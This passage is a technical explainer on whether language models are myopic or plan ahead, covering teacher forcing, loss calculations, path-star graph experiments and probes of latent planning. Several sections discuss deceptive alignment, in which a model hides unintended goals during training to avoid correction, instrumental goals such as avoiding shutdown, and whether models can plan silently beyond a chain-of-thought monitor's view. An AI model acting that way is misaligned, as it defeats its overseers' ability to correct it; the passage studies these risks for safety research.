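By contrast, errors on both numbers adjust the shared part, f. If y can hold only so much information, training will push f towards a good compromise between the two predictions, and when z₁ is easy to predict, most of f's capacity will go to z₂. So f is not value-myopic, but it is still consequence-blind, because changing the prediction of z₁ cannot change the z₁ that g₂ receives. This depends on teacher forcing. If g₂ received g₁'s own output, and the error could pass back through that output, training would push f to make g₁ do calculations that help with z₂.

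A transformer uses the same parameters to produce the word at every position, so a training method that took account of a word's effects could adjust all of those parameters.

### A calculation with two words

Suppose 60% of documents continue a certain phrase with word A and 40% with word B. Ten equally likely words can follow A, but only one can follow B.

The most likely first word is A, but the most likely pair starts with B. Each of the ten pairs that start with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while B and its one follower have a probability of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A program that always takes the most likely next token will write A and so produce one of the less likely pairs. If the program instead draws each token at random from the correct probabilities, it will write A 60% of the time and produce every pair with the same frequency as in the documents.

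Could the model lower its loss by moving some probability to B, whose follower is so easy to predict? Let q be the probability it gives to A. If it already predicts the second words correctly, its average loss over the two tokens is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q \;-\; 0.4\ln(1-q) \;+\; 0.6\ln 10$$

The last term is the loss from guessing among ten words after A, which is 1.382 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The 0.6 in that term is the share of documents that contain A. The model can't change that share, so q doesn't appear there. The sum of the first two terms is smallest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.673 nats. Moving q to 0.5 raises it to 0.693, so the loss on the first word rises by 0.020 nats. The loss on the second word doesn't fall, because the model predicts that word from the true text, which still has A in 60% of cases.

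The result changes if the second prediction follows a first word written by the model instead of the one in the training text, with everything else kept the same. The last term becomes q ln 10, and moving q from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts it from 1.382 to 1.151. That reduction of 0.230 far exceeds the 0.020 increase in loss on the first word, and training would keep lowering q until A had a probability of only about 0.21. The model would then favour predictable text and lose some accuracy.

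The first result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets its best average score by stating the true probabilities. A forum commenter used this to argue that an ideal predictor would arrive at the same distribution whether it predicted greedily or with later tokens in mind. A real model has limited capacity and will get some probabilities wrong, but there's no particular reason to expect these errors to favour words with easy continuations.

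### Scoring two tokens together

The effect of habryka's proposal to score two-token continuations jointly depends on which pair gets the score. If it is the pair in the real document, the chain rule gives

$$-\log p(x_1, x_2 \mid c) = -\log p(x_1 \mid c) - \log p(x_2 \mid c, x_1)$$

where c is the text so far. The right-hand side is the ordinary next-token loss at two positions. If a document has A and then one of its ten followers, the separate penalties are 0.511 and 2.303, and the joint penalty is −ln 0.06, or 2.813. The gradients are equal too, so training on pairs would produce the same model as before. With overlapping pairs, nearly every token would simply count twice.

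habryka had met the "a a a a" objection by keeping the real document as the standard. That answer is rather costly for his own proposal, because with log-probability as the score it then amounts to ordinary pretraining. (Multi-token prediction, where a model predicts several tokens from one position, also takes its targets from existing text and so adds no reward for steering.)

To change the incentive, training has to score something that the model wrote, as in habryka's other suggestion of comparing whole sentences character by character. The same comparison can be made for A and B by counting words instead of characters. A model that writes A and one of its followers will match the document on 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66 words on average, while one that writes B and its follower will match on 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Training would therefore favour B, the less likely first word, because of the word that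 follows it. The resulting model is a two-token reasoner in habryka's sense, but a poor model of the documents, since it never writes A, which most of them contain.

Scoring the model's text by its probability would be worse. The commenter who raised the objection explained why with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 repetitive continuations with an average probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, and nearly 10¹⁶ normal ones with an average of 10⁻¹⁶. A repetitive continuation is then, on average, a million times as likely as a normal one, but all the repetitive ones together have a probability of only one in a million, so random sampling will almost never produce one. If a developer instead trained the model on its most probable outputs, nearly all the training data would be repetitive.

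So a text's probability is a good measure of how well a model predicts other people's writing, but a bad target for the model's own writing. The commenter thought that attempts to find a better score would lead to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the developer free to choose what counts as good. habryka had wanted to stay within prediction and avoid training on human approval, but the arithmetic makes that difficult. A developer who wants the model to choose words for their effects needs some standard other than log-probability for judging the model's text.

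### Why safety researchers wanted myopic models

Evan Hubinger and other AI safety researchers saw myopia as a possible defence against deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model has goals that its developers didn't intend, behaves well during training so that they won't correct it, and acts on its goals once they release it. Such a model has to give up something now to gain something later, so a system that never does this would have no motive to deceive.

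Hubinger distinguished between two strengths of myopia. A system with per-episode myopia optimises only for its current task, such as a single debate in a training scheme where AI systems debate each other. If it optimised for all its debates together, it might misbehave in a way that helped it only in a later one. He considered per-episode myopia hard to check, because once a system plans several steps ahead, it is hard to tell whether its planning stops at the end of the episode. Per-step myopia, where only the present step counts, looked easier to check, because one would only have to find out whether the system plans over several steps at all. This check is less simple for language models, because a model that works out "orangutan" in order to choose "an" is looking ahead only to get the present word right. Finding look-ahead in a model therefore isn't enough to show that it sacrifices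 anything now for a later gain.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* presents consequence-blindness as the main reason for hope. A consequence-blind system ignores the effects of its outputs. Many worries about advanced AI concern instrumental goals, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for almost any further aim. A consequence-blind system has no use for them. The post compares such a system to an agent that treats every other decision in the world, including its own later ones, as unaffected by what it does now, and so wouldn't do anything to help its future self.

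Consequence-blindness is easier to get in practice, because pretraining on human text already produces it, while value myopia requires developers to block gradients between positions. The post mentions informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI company, on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking the gradients hardly hurt the smallest model but did more harm as size increased, which matches the trend that Wu and colleagues found. The experimenters published no figures and asked readers not to treat the result as strong evidence.

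One commenter on a related experiment doubted that this kind of myopia was one of the five most important things to check when looking for deceptive alignment.

Pretraining doesn't reward steering, but it could in principle still produce a model that steers. The loss gives some protection, because shifting any probability toward convenient words makes the model less accurate on the training text, as the move from 0.6 to 0.5 did. A tendency to steer would therefore have to stay inactive on that text and appear only in other circumstances, such as when the model continues its own output. Nobody has given a convincing reason to expect this tendency, but the training objective can't rule it out.

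### How goal-directed text appears anyway

Even a model that ignores consequences when it predicts the next word can write goal-directed text, because it learned from text written by people with goals. Suppose experienced negotiators prefer opening B to opening A because of where it leads. B will then be more common in their transcripts, and an accurate model will give it a higher probability. The model has copied a choice that people made for its consequences. If a user lets it negotiate, it will act much like a negotiator.

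*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes this as a difference between a simulator and the characters it simulates. A consequence-blind model that predicts people who seek power will write characters who act to gain it. Goals that a planner would adopt only as a means to other goals can therefore appear in the output as part of the role. Consequence-blindness limits why training produces a behaviour, but hardly limits which behaviours it can produce. This weakens the safety argument considerably, since a reader may see no difference between the model's output and a planner's.

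Imitation has limits, as habryka's example of the forgotten problem statement showed. The model learns to imitate choices that helped human writers in their situation, including some that don't help a language model.

The argument for consequence-blindness also assumes that the training text is independent of the model. This assumption is weaker when the text includes output from earlier language models. One reader of the post objected that a model and another that learns from its output are still separate systems, so there is no loop. That seems right for a single round of training on a fixed collection of text. But if a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own recent output, what the model writes affects what it later learns.

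The two-word example suggests that the result depends on how the developer selects the output. If the model samples from its probabilities and the developer keeps everything, A again makes up about 60% of cases in the next version's training data. If the model always writes the most likely token, B disappears. If the developer keeps only texts that turned out well in some respect, and those beginning with B turn out well more often, B becomes more common because of what followed it. The process as a whole can therefore favour words for their consequences even if every step uses ordinary next-token loss. Another reader thought that cheap methods of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) had made it more likely that a model's output would soon be used for training.

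The post also claims, more speculatively, that larger models often notice that they are continuing their own text rather than a human document. Such a model would have evidence that its predictions affect what it reads next. One commenter was very doubtful and asked for examples, while another had seen the same thing but wasn't allowed to share the outputs. A later commenter objected that pretraining penalises a model for claiming to be a language model unless its training text contains such claims. Without a reproducible demonstration, the claim is weak evidence.

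Later training can take a word's consequences into account more directly. In a comment added after OpenAI released o1, a reader noted that *How LLMs are and are not myopic* no longer described a model like o1, because reinforcement learning on its chain of thought makes each token part of the input for the next and rewards the result. For models trained this way, consequence-blindness describes only the pretraining stage.

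### The steering experiment

In 2022, two researchers looked for signs of this change in InstructGPT, a series of OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between two answers, such as a string of abuse and conspiracy theories (A) and a friendly offer of help (B). They recorded only the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" as the next token. They reasoned that, because the letters themselves are harmless, a model that avoided "A" must be anticipating the text it would then have to write.

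The researchers ran more than 1,000 prompts, with the options in different orders. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the harmless answer. The original GPT-3 models gave the two letters nearly equal probability, as did InstructGPT in control trials. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of prompts suggests, because the prompts combined only about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates. The researchers advised readers to imagine wider error bars.

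They later concluded that the experiment couldn't settle the question. The abusive text is already in the prompt, next to the letter A, so a model that never anticipates anything could have learned to avoid letters that appear beside abuse. To distinguish the two explanations, they designed a second experiment comparing prompts where a bare letter would do as an answer with prompts where the model would have to repeat the whole text. Only a model that anticipates its own output should avoid "A" more strongly in the second case. They said this experiment was under way but gave no results.

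A critic argued that if a prompt describes a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive, even a purely predictive model will avoid the letter that leads to abuse, because that letter is unlikely in such a dialogue. The researchers agreed that avoiding the letter for this reason would not be evidence against myopia. Another commenter suspected that fine-tuning mostly attaches rewards to predictions about later text that the model already makes. If so, the change in behaviour wouldn't require a new kind of look-ahead.

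The way OpenAI trained these models makes the result even harder to interpret. The researchers first thought the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later learned that OpenAI had trained most of them on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is next-token training on selected text, much like the loop in which B becomes common because texts beginning with it turn out well. The models may have learned to avoid abuse simply because abusive outputs didn't get top scores.

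The researchers also proposed a cleaner test for models with only pretraining. Suppose that "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, and that in one case a strange symbol follows it, then a long row of a's. A consequence-blind model should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this". A model that steers toward easy predictions should give it more, because the a's are easy to predict. Finding suitable cases would require searching an enormous collection of text. Training a small model on artificial text with known probabilities, like those of A and B, would avoid the search, but the results would be weaker evidence about large models.

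### Cooperating with a future self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides a test, developed outside language modelling, of whether a learning method is consequence-blind. It covers systems whose outputs change their own later inputs. For instance, a news recommender can get better at predicting clicks by modelling its users better or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Driving users away raises the score, so there is an incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

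Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward for each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the system did at the previous step, defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 and lowers its next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithms to give no weight to future rewards, so a system that ignores the later consequences of its actions should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the system is acting to increase its future rewards.

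A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, passed almost every time. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Cooperative learners benefit from their own earlier cooperation, so they score better and the outer loop copies them.

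A related test on plain prediction gave similar results. The system had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next round. Systems trained the ordinary way learned to guess about zero, while population-based training often led to higher guesses, which increased the current error but reduced later error.

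Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, even though it put no weight on future rewards. The algorithm keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action. A system that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. The averages therefore mix the effect of the present move with that of the previous one, and the advantage of defecting can disappear. The system then acts as if it cared about its next step, although it has no foresight. So setting the weight on the future to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

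As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of cooperation went to a different learner. This brought cooperation close to the baseline in most conditions of the two tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

All these failures depend on a model's predictions changing what it reads next, which doesn't happen in pretraining on a fixed text. An outer loop could restore this connection if a company trains several versions of a model, lets them write, and builds on the one whose results it likes best. The company would then be selecting for the consequences of what the models write, even if each training run is myopic. With only a handful of versions and months between selections, this effect is probably weak compared with gradient descent.

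In 2023, one of the test's designers proposed two ways to apply it to language models. The first was to explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording, and a model could cooperate only because it imitates cooperative people. The second was to fine-tune the model on the game with rewards for the present step only. He would have regarded cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence that the model was dangerous. He also worried that a capable model might recognise the test, since its training text probably includes the paper. Testing in an invented language might make imitation less likely. No results from a language model seem to have followed.

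In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though for a different purpose. They rewarded it for its total payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then also behaved more selfishly in tasks it hadn't trained on, including a game about dividing money and a questionnaire on narcissism. The result doesn't measure foresight, because defecting against an opponent who always cooperates is the best policy for both short-sighted and far-sighted players. For the safety argument, it is still a warning that fine-tuning on one narrow game can change how a model treats others elsewhere, whatever kind of myopia it had after pretraining.

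## Why can next-token training fail on problems that need looking ahead?

Sometimes the right next word depends on something that comes later in the text. A model then has to look ahead to predict well, and doing so lowers its loss. dxu relied on this to argue that a model trained on the writing of planners would learn to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle for which this argument fails. All the answers in the training data are correct, and nobody can predict the beginning of an answer reliably without looking ahead, yet the models they trained only learned to guess. Other researchers have since got models to solve the puzzle. Much of the disagreement now is about whether training will find a solution that a transformer can carry out.

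### One decision and a list of edges

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central node and never meet. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three paths:

```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model gets this graph as a list of its nine connections, or edges, rather than as a drawing. The edges are pairs of numbers in random order, for example 5 10, 8 2, 4 9, 1 3, 2 7, 4 5, 10 6, 4 8, 9 1. The question then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7. The numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph, so nothing the model memorises about node 8 will help it with the next graph.

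The only difficult decision is where to go from 4. The path could continue to 8, 9 or 5, and the edges at 4 don't show which is right. It is easier for a person to work backward from the goal than to follow each path to its end. The only edge that leads to 7 comes from 2, and the only edge that leads to 2 comes from 8, which is next to the start. The model must therefore work out the rest of the answer before it writes the 8.

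A model that guesses among the three neighbours has an average penalty of at least ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, for this token. A model that traces the path back from the goal can reduce this penalty to zero. So the loss favours looking ahead, provided that gradient descent can find the method.

### How the revealed answer removes the lesson

With teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the true answer up to that point. This makes most of the nodes very easy:

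| Node to predict | Answer so far | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Trace 7 back to 2, and 2 back to 8 |
| 2 | 4 8 | Find the edge that starts with 8 |
| 7 | 4 8 2 | Find the edge that starts with 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the method in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that used his coach's involuntary cues to tap out answers to arithmetic problems. Here the cue is the true preceding node, which the model won't have when it must write the answer itself.

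Looking up an edge is a simple operation for attention, so a model learns it quickly and then predicts every node after the first almost perfectly. Those nodes produce almost no error, and therefore almost no gradient. Errors at later positions can normally train earlier ones to prepare useful information, but here the later positions already have what they need, since the 8 is in the text and the edge list supplies the 2. More data wouldn't help, because looking up the edge works on every example.

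If the answer had been hidden, predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn to find 8. To predict 2 without seeing 8, the model would have to find the node before 7, which is one step back from the goal. After learning this, it could find 8 by taking the same step twice. Each earlier node on the path would require one more step back. Because the cheat lets the model predict the later nodes without working backward, it gets no practice on the shorter searches and has to learn the longest one directly.

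Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the longest exercise may be nearly impossible to learn by itself. Suppose that at each step the model can apply one of several candidate operations, such as finding the current node in the edge list and reading the token *k* places before it, for different values of *k*. One wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, and everything after it is useless. A model that has three of four steps right does no better than one that guesses, so the loss gives no sign that it is getting closer. If C is the set of candidates and the path takes *l* steps, the learner may have to try up to

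$$|C|^{\,l}$$

combinations. With ten candidates, this is 10,000 for a path of four steps and 10²⁰ for one of twenty.

Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge an important exception to this argument. If the model tends to use the same operation at every step, it has only about |C| possibilities to try, or ten in this example. Tracing a path repeats one operation, so the exponential count may greatly overstate how hard this puzzle is. They reply that one could design variants in which the steps differ.

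### What the models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two transformers, GPT-Mini and GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They trained Mamba and the small GPT-Mini from scratch, while GPT-2 large had already been pretrained. Each experiment used 200,000 training graphs with labels from 0 to 99, and the test graphs were new but had the same shape. The table gives the percentage of test paths that each model got completely right. Path length counts the nodes, including the central one.

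| Graph | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 paths of length 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of these scores are what we would expect from a model that picks a path at random and follows it. The models that took less compute to train did no better after as many as 500 passes through the data. On the widest graphs, the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

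To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the start node first in the answer and let the model continue. On all but the widest graphs, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Compounding errors can't explain the failure, because GPT-Mini rarely went wrong after a correct first node, even on paths of length 40. Most of the models were also almost perfect when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start.

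In the most informative test, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 large to output only the first node after the start. The model still did about as well as chance, with 50.2% correct for two paths and 10.4% for ten. Since the first node is just as hard to learn without the cheat, the cheat does its harm by taking away the easier exercises, not by pulling the model towards a bad solution for the first node. The test doesn't explain why a model can't learn to trace four edges from 200,000 correct first steps.

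### Can a transformer represent the solution?

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a six-layer transformer and two million training graphs for each number of paths. All 11 runs failed for every graph shape. Using a programming language called RASP, Frydenlund proved that a transformer can do the necessary computation in a single forward pass, so the failures can't be explained by a transformer being unable to do it. Each valid RASP program corresponds to at least one transformer that does the same thing, though training may never produce that transformer.

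The simpler programs work on all the paths at once. They start from the last edge of each path and pass the name of the path's end node back, one edge at a time. In the example, the edge from 4 to 8 ends up labeled 7, the edge from 4 to 9 labeled 3, and the edge from 4 to 5 labeled 6. The model then only has to pick the edge labeled with the goal. Each step back takes at least one layer, so longer paths need proportionally more layers. A more complicated program doubles the distance covered each round, and could cover 16 edges in four rounds instead of 16.

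The solution is harder for a language model that reads from left to right. In the shuffled list above, "8 2" comes before "2 7", so the model can't connect the two edges until it reaches "2 7". If the edges came in the opposite order, it could connect them at "8 2". The solution needs separate rules for the two cases, which may be part of why training doesn't find it.

All 11 runs succeeded with up to five paths when Frydenlund put the question before the graph and kept each path's edges together and in order. This is rather weak evidence of planning, because that ordering always puts the right node a fixed number of places before the goal in the list. Every run failed when the edges were shuffled again.

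Frydenlund also found that the models were overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training set. With 100 labels and two paths of length 5, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations of graph and goal, so a training set of two million will rarely contain the same graph with two different goals. Adding such pairs, which show that the goal matters, reduced overfitting. A few runs then succeeded with a model that reads the graph in both directions before writing its answer from left to right with teacher forcing. At best, with three paths, 45% of its runs succeeded. The ordinary left-to-right model still failed every time.

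### Easier versions of the same problem

A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary left-to-right models to learn the task. Training used newly generated graphs throughout, 100 million examples in all, so that the models couldn't memorise a fixed set. With this change alone, the models still guessed, even when the graph had only nine nodes. Several further changes did get them to learn the task.

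In one of these set-ups, the question sometimes gives a node partway along the path instead of the one at its end. If it gives 8, the first step is already in the question. If it gives 2, the model has to go back one step to find 8, and if it gives 7, two steps. Training on a mixture of longer and shorter paths also worked on small graphs, as did hiding parts of the true answer or training on certain branching trees. Frydenlund attributes all these successes to the model getting shorter versions of the problem that it can build on. In some of these set-ups, the models learn the task even though the Clever Hans cheat is still available. The cheat therefore matters mainly when a task has no other source of easier versions of the problem.

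The results are fragile. Another group had tried asking for nodes partway along the path and reported that it didn't work. When Frydenlund repeated this under similar conditions, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so a researcher who did only a few runs could easily have seen only failures. None of the changes worked well on graphs with many paths or long paths.

In one failed attempt at the puzzle, Frydenlund had models write out the first and last node of every path before answering. In the example, they would have to pair 8 with 7, 9 with 3 and 5 with 6. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could typically write the correct first node of a pair, but not the matching last node. Getting from 8 to 7 involves no decision, since each node has only one successor. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the graph from its shuffled edges, and that the puzzle may not really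 be about planning. This seems right about the choice between paths, which is trivial for a model that can trace them. But tracing where a step leads, several steps ahead and without writing anything down, is a large part of what people usually mean by looking ahead.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) had already found that small transformers could learn to search more general graphs when trained on an unlimited supply of generated problems with the right distribution. The models search from every node at once. For each node they keep a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. Sets that cover two steps can be joined into sets that cover four, and then eight, so the number of nodes a model can search grows exponentially with its number of layers.

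Saparov and colleagues trained models on both shallow and deep searches, and the models could search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one forward pass. But they found that learning became harder as the graphs grew, and that neither larger models nor written-out search solved this. They also didn't train left-to-right models on path-star graphs, so their models' success and the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported come from somewhat different tasks. Frydenlund attributes the difference to the variety of path lengths and graph shapes in Saparov and colleagues' training data.

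### How deep can training get without easier problems?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) distinguishes what a transformer can represent from what it discovers in training. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems shows that a transformer can carry out a deep search, but the easy problems guide it to the method. Xu and colleagues wanted to know how deep a search a model would discover without that guidance.

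Researchers trained models on path-star graphs to output only the first node on the way to the goal, which leaves no later nodes to copy. Each training run used a single depth, the number of steps from the centre to the goal. They left out depth two, where the answer is the node next to the goal. If a model learned to solve graphs of depth three, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on depth four, and so on. A model does better than guessing only if it gets every step right, so training gives no signal for getting only some of the steps right.

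Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so they converted accuracy into a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where *k* is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and counted a depth as solved if the model did significantly better than guessing on at least one of these. The table shows the greatest depth each model reached. In the names of the Qwen models, which have open weights, the last number gives the size in billions of parameters.

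| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none (three examples in the prompt) | 7 |

The small transformer's result is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's, although Xu and colleagues present it as evidence against a complete failure. A path of length 5 has four steps, which was also too many for the small transformer here.

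The failures are abrupt. At depth three, the small transformer was perfect with up to five branches, but at depth four it only guessed. Giving it up to 32 layers, more attention heads or larger hidden states didn't help. During training, it first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. In the successful runs with three or more branches, the attention patterns suggest that the model traces the path back from the goal.

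A larger model can handle more branches but not much more depth. Qwen 2.5 7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer. It could handle ten branches, which the small transformer could not, but it got no further than depth three.

The exact depths in the table are probably less certain than they look. At depth five, Qwen 3 32B was almost perfect with four and five branches but did no better than chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. There is no obvious reason why two branches should be harder than five, so luck in training presumably plays a part, and repeated runs might move some of these limits by a step. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs for each configuration. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would change much, because the drop from near-perfect accuracy to chance is so sudden, but they can't rule it out.

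The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from prompting rather than fine-tuning, because outsiders can't fine-tune this model. Xu and colleagues switched off its hidden reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, and it beat guessing at depth seven but not at eight. Without examples, it reached depth five. They take seven as a lower limit on what fine-tuning could achieve, since the other models did at least as well fine-tuned as prompted. But GPT-5.4's earlier training may well have included graph problems with worked solutions, in which case it didn't learn the method from final answers alone. The version they tested dates from March 2026, and newer models may reach greater depths.

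The clearest evidence that discovering a solution is a separate problem from representing it comes from testing models at depths they hadn't trained on. The best models trained only on depth five still beat guessing at depths up to eight. But when Xu and colleagues trained models directly on depth six, seven or eight, the models never did better than guessing. These models could therefore represent a solution to the deeper problems, but they didn't discover one by training on those problems.

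Models also reach a limit in carrying out the method. When they failed on deeper graphs, many of their wrong answers were nodes on the correct path that weren't next to the start. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors, apparently because it traced the path back from the goal and stopped too early.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the path backwards before answering, so the correct output for the example would be 7 2 8. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and could then handle paths of 20 steps, which shows that the puzzle itself is not hard.

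They then removed the written steps one at a time for the small transformer, until it had to do the whole search without writing any steps. It solved graphs of depth six with two branches, twice the depth it had learned to solve from answers alone. With three or more branches it still couldn't get past depth three, so its size probably does limit it on wider graphs.

Xu and colleagues find these limits somewhat reassuring for people who monitor AI systems by reading their chain of thought, because a model that can't make a long plan silently has to write it down, where a monitor can find it. But the limits apply to models that learn from final answers at a single depth. Saparov and colleagues trained small models on problems of mixed difficulty, and those models could search 15 steps ahead without writing anything. Real training data is surely mixed as well, so a limit of seven steps on this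 puzzle shouldn't make monitors very confident that models can't make long plans silently on other tasks.

### From graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training on novels could cause the same trouble. In their example, two friends, Alex and Bob, want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. He then reveals that he is a double agent who was ordered to attack and failed on purpose, and he passes on the secrets Alex needs to win. The novelist must have decided on this explanation before writing the attack. But during training, a model predicts the explanation after seeing the friendship and the failed attack, so it may be able to fit the explanation by simple deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would never learn to plan a twist, and would instead invent arbitrary twists and then explain them as best it could.

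The researchers didn't test whether the failure affects ordinary text, and they say this is unclear. The closest they came was an experiment on adding three-digit numbers, where a model needed more examples to learn when the earlier digits of the answer were visible during training. A visible digit can reveal something about the next one. For example, if two random digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is 0 in 20% of cases and never 9. The harm they report is slower learning, which is much milder than the failure on the graphs.

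Looking ahead is probably easier to learn from ordinary text than from the puzzle. Even a vague idea of where a story is going helps a reader predict its next words a little better, whereas knowing half of a path in the puzzle doesn't help at all. Text also contains easier versions of the same problem. A joke sets up its punchline in a sentence or two, a short story prepares its ending over several pages, and a novel may take hundreds. A similar mixture of short and long paths allowed models to learn graph search. Frydenlund adds that the nodes in the puzzle have no meaning, and expects that meaningful ones would make it much easier to see which belong together. Frydenlund also doubts that the failure extends to complex tasks and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

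The conditions for failure probably do occur in some kinds of text. A proof in a calculus textbook may begin by choosing δ = ε/7 because the author has worked out that the terms in the last line will then add up to less than ε. Once the 7 is on the page, each later line follows from the ones before it by routine algebra, so those lines do little to teach a model how to find the 7. The author probably found it by working backwards from the result, and published proofs usually leave that work out.

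## What planning has been found inside trained models?

Path-star graphs are an artificial test, and a model that fails it may still have learned to plan by training on ordinary text. To find out, researchers read a model's hidden states while it writes, and change them to see how the text changes. In several models they have found plans for a coming word, usually no more than a line ahead and often much less. But when a problem takes many steps, the answer seems to appear in the hidden states only once the model has written nearly all the steps.

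### What counts as a plan

Researchers often start by fitting a probe, either a simple formula or a small network, to the hidden states. Even if a probe at one position can predict the word the model will write eight tokens later, the model may not have planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could do the same for a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though counting in twos takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

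A powerful enough probe may compute information that the model itself doesn't represent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Its developers could recover the whole board from its hidden states, but they used nonlinear probes, which may have worked out the board themselves. They got better evidence when they edited the board in the hidden states and the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that representing the present board is different from representing the positions that could follow from it.

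Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning in hidden states without writing the plan down. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, beyond the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word.

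The main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a good model will continue with "an accountant". A model that chose the article before the noun would do best to choose "a", which is far more common, and would then need a noun like "bookkeeper". To write "an" reliably, it has to choose "accountant" first. A researcher can look for a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" and erase it. If the model then becomes less likely to write "accountant", that is evidence of forward planning. If it also becomes less likely to write "an", that is evidence of backward planning too.

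A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only the first condition. It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation could stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" whichever city came next, so the representation hasn't shaped the word in between.

The second condition makes latent planning almost the reverse of pre-caching, which by definition doesn't help predict the next token. The representation of "accountant" helps predict the article that comes next, so the ordinary loss rewards it even without any signal from later positions. Latent planning is also compatible with consequence-blindness. The model can write "an" because a person who had "accountant" in mind would write "an", without any incentive to make the noun easier to predict.

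### From GPT-3 to Future Lens

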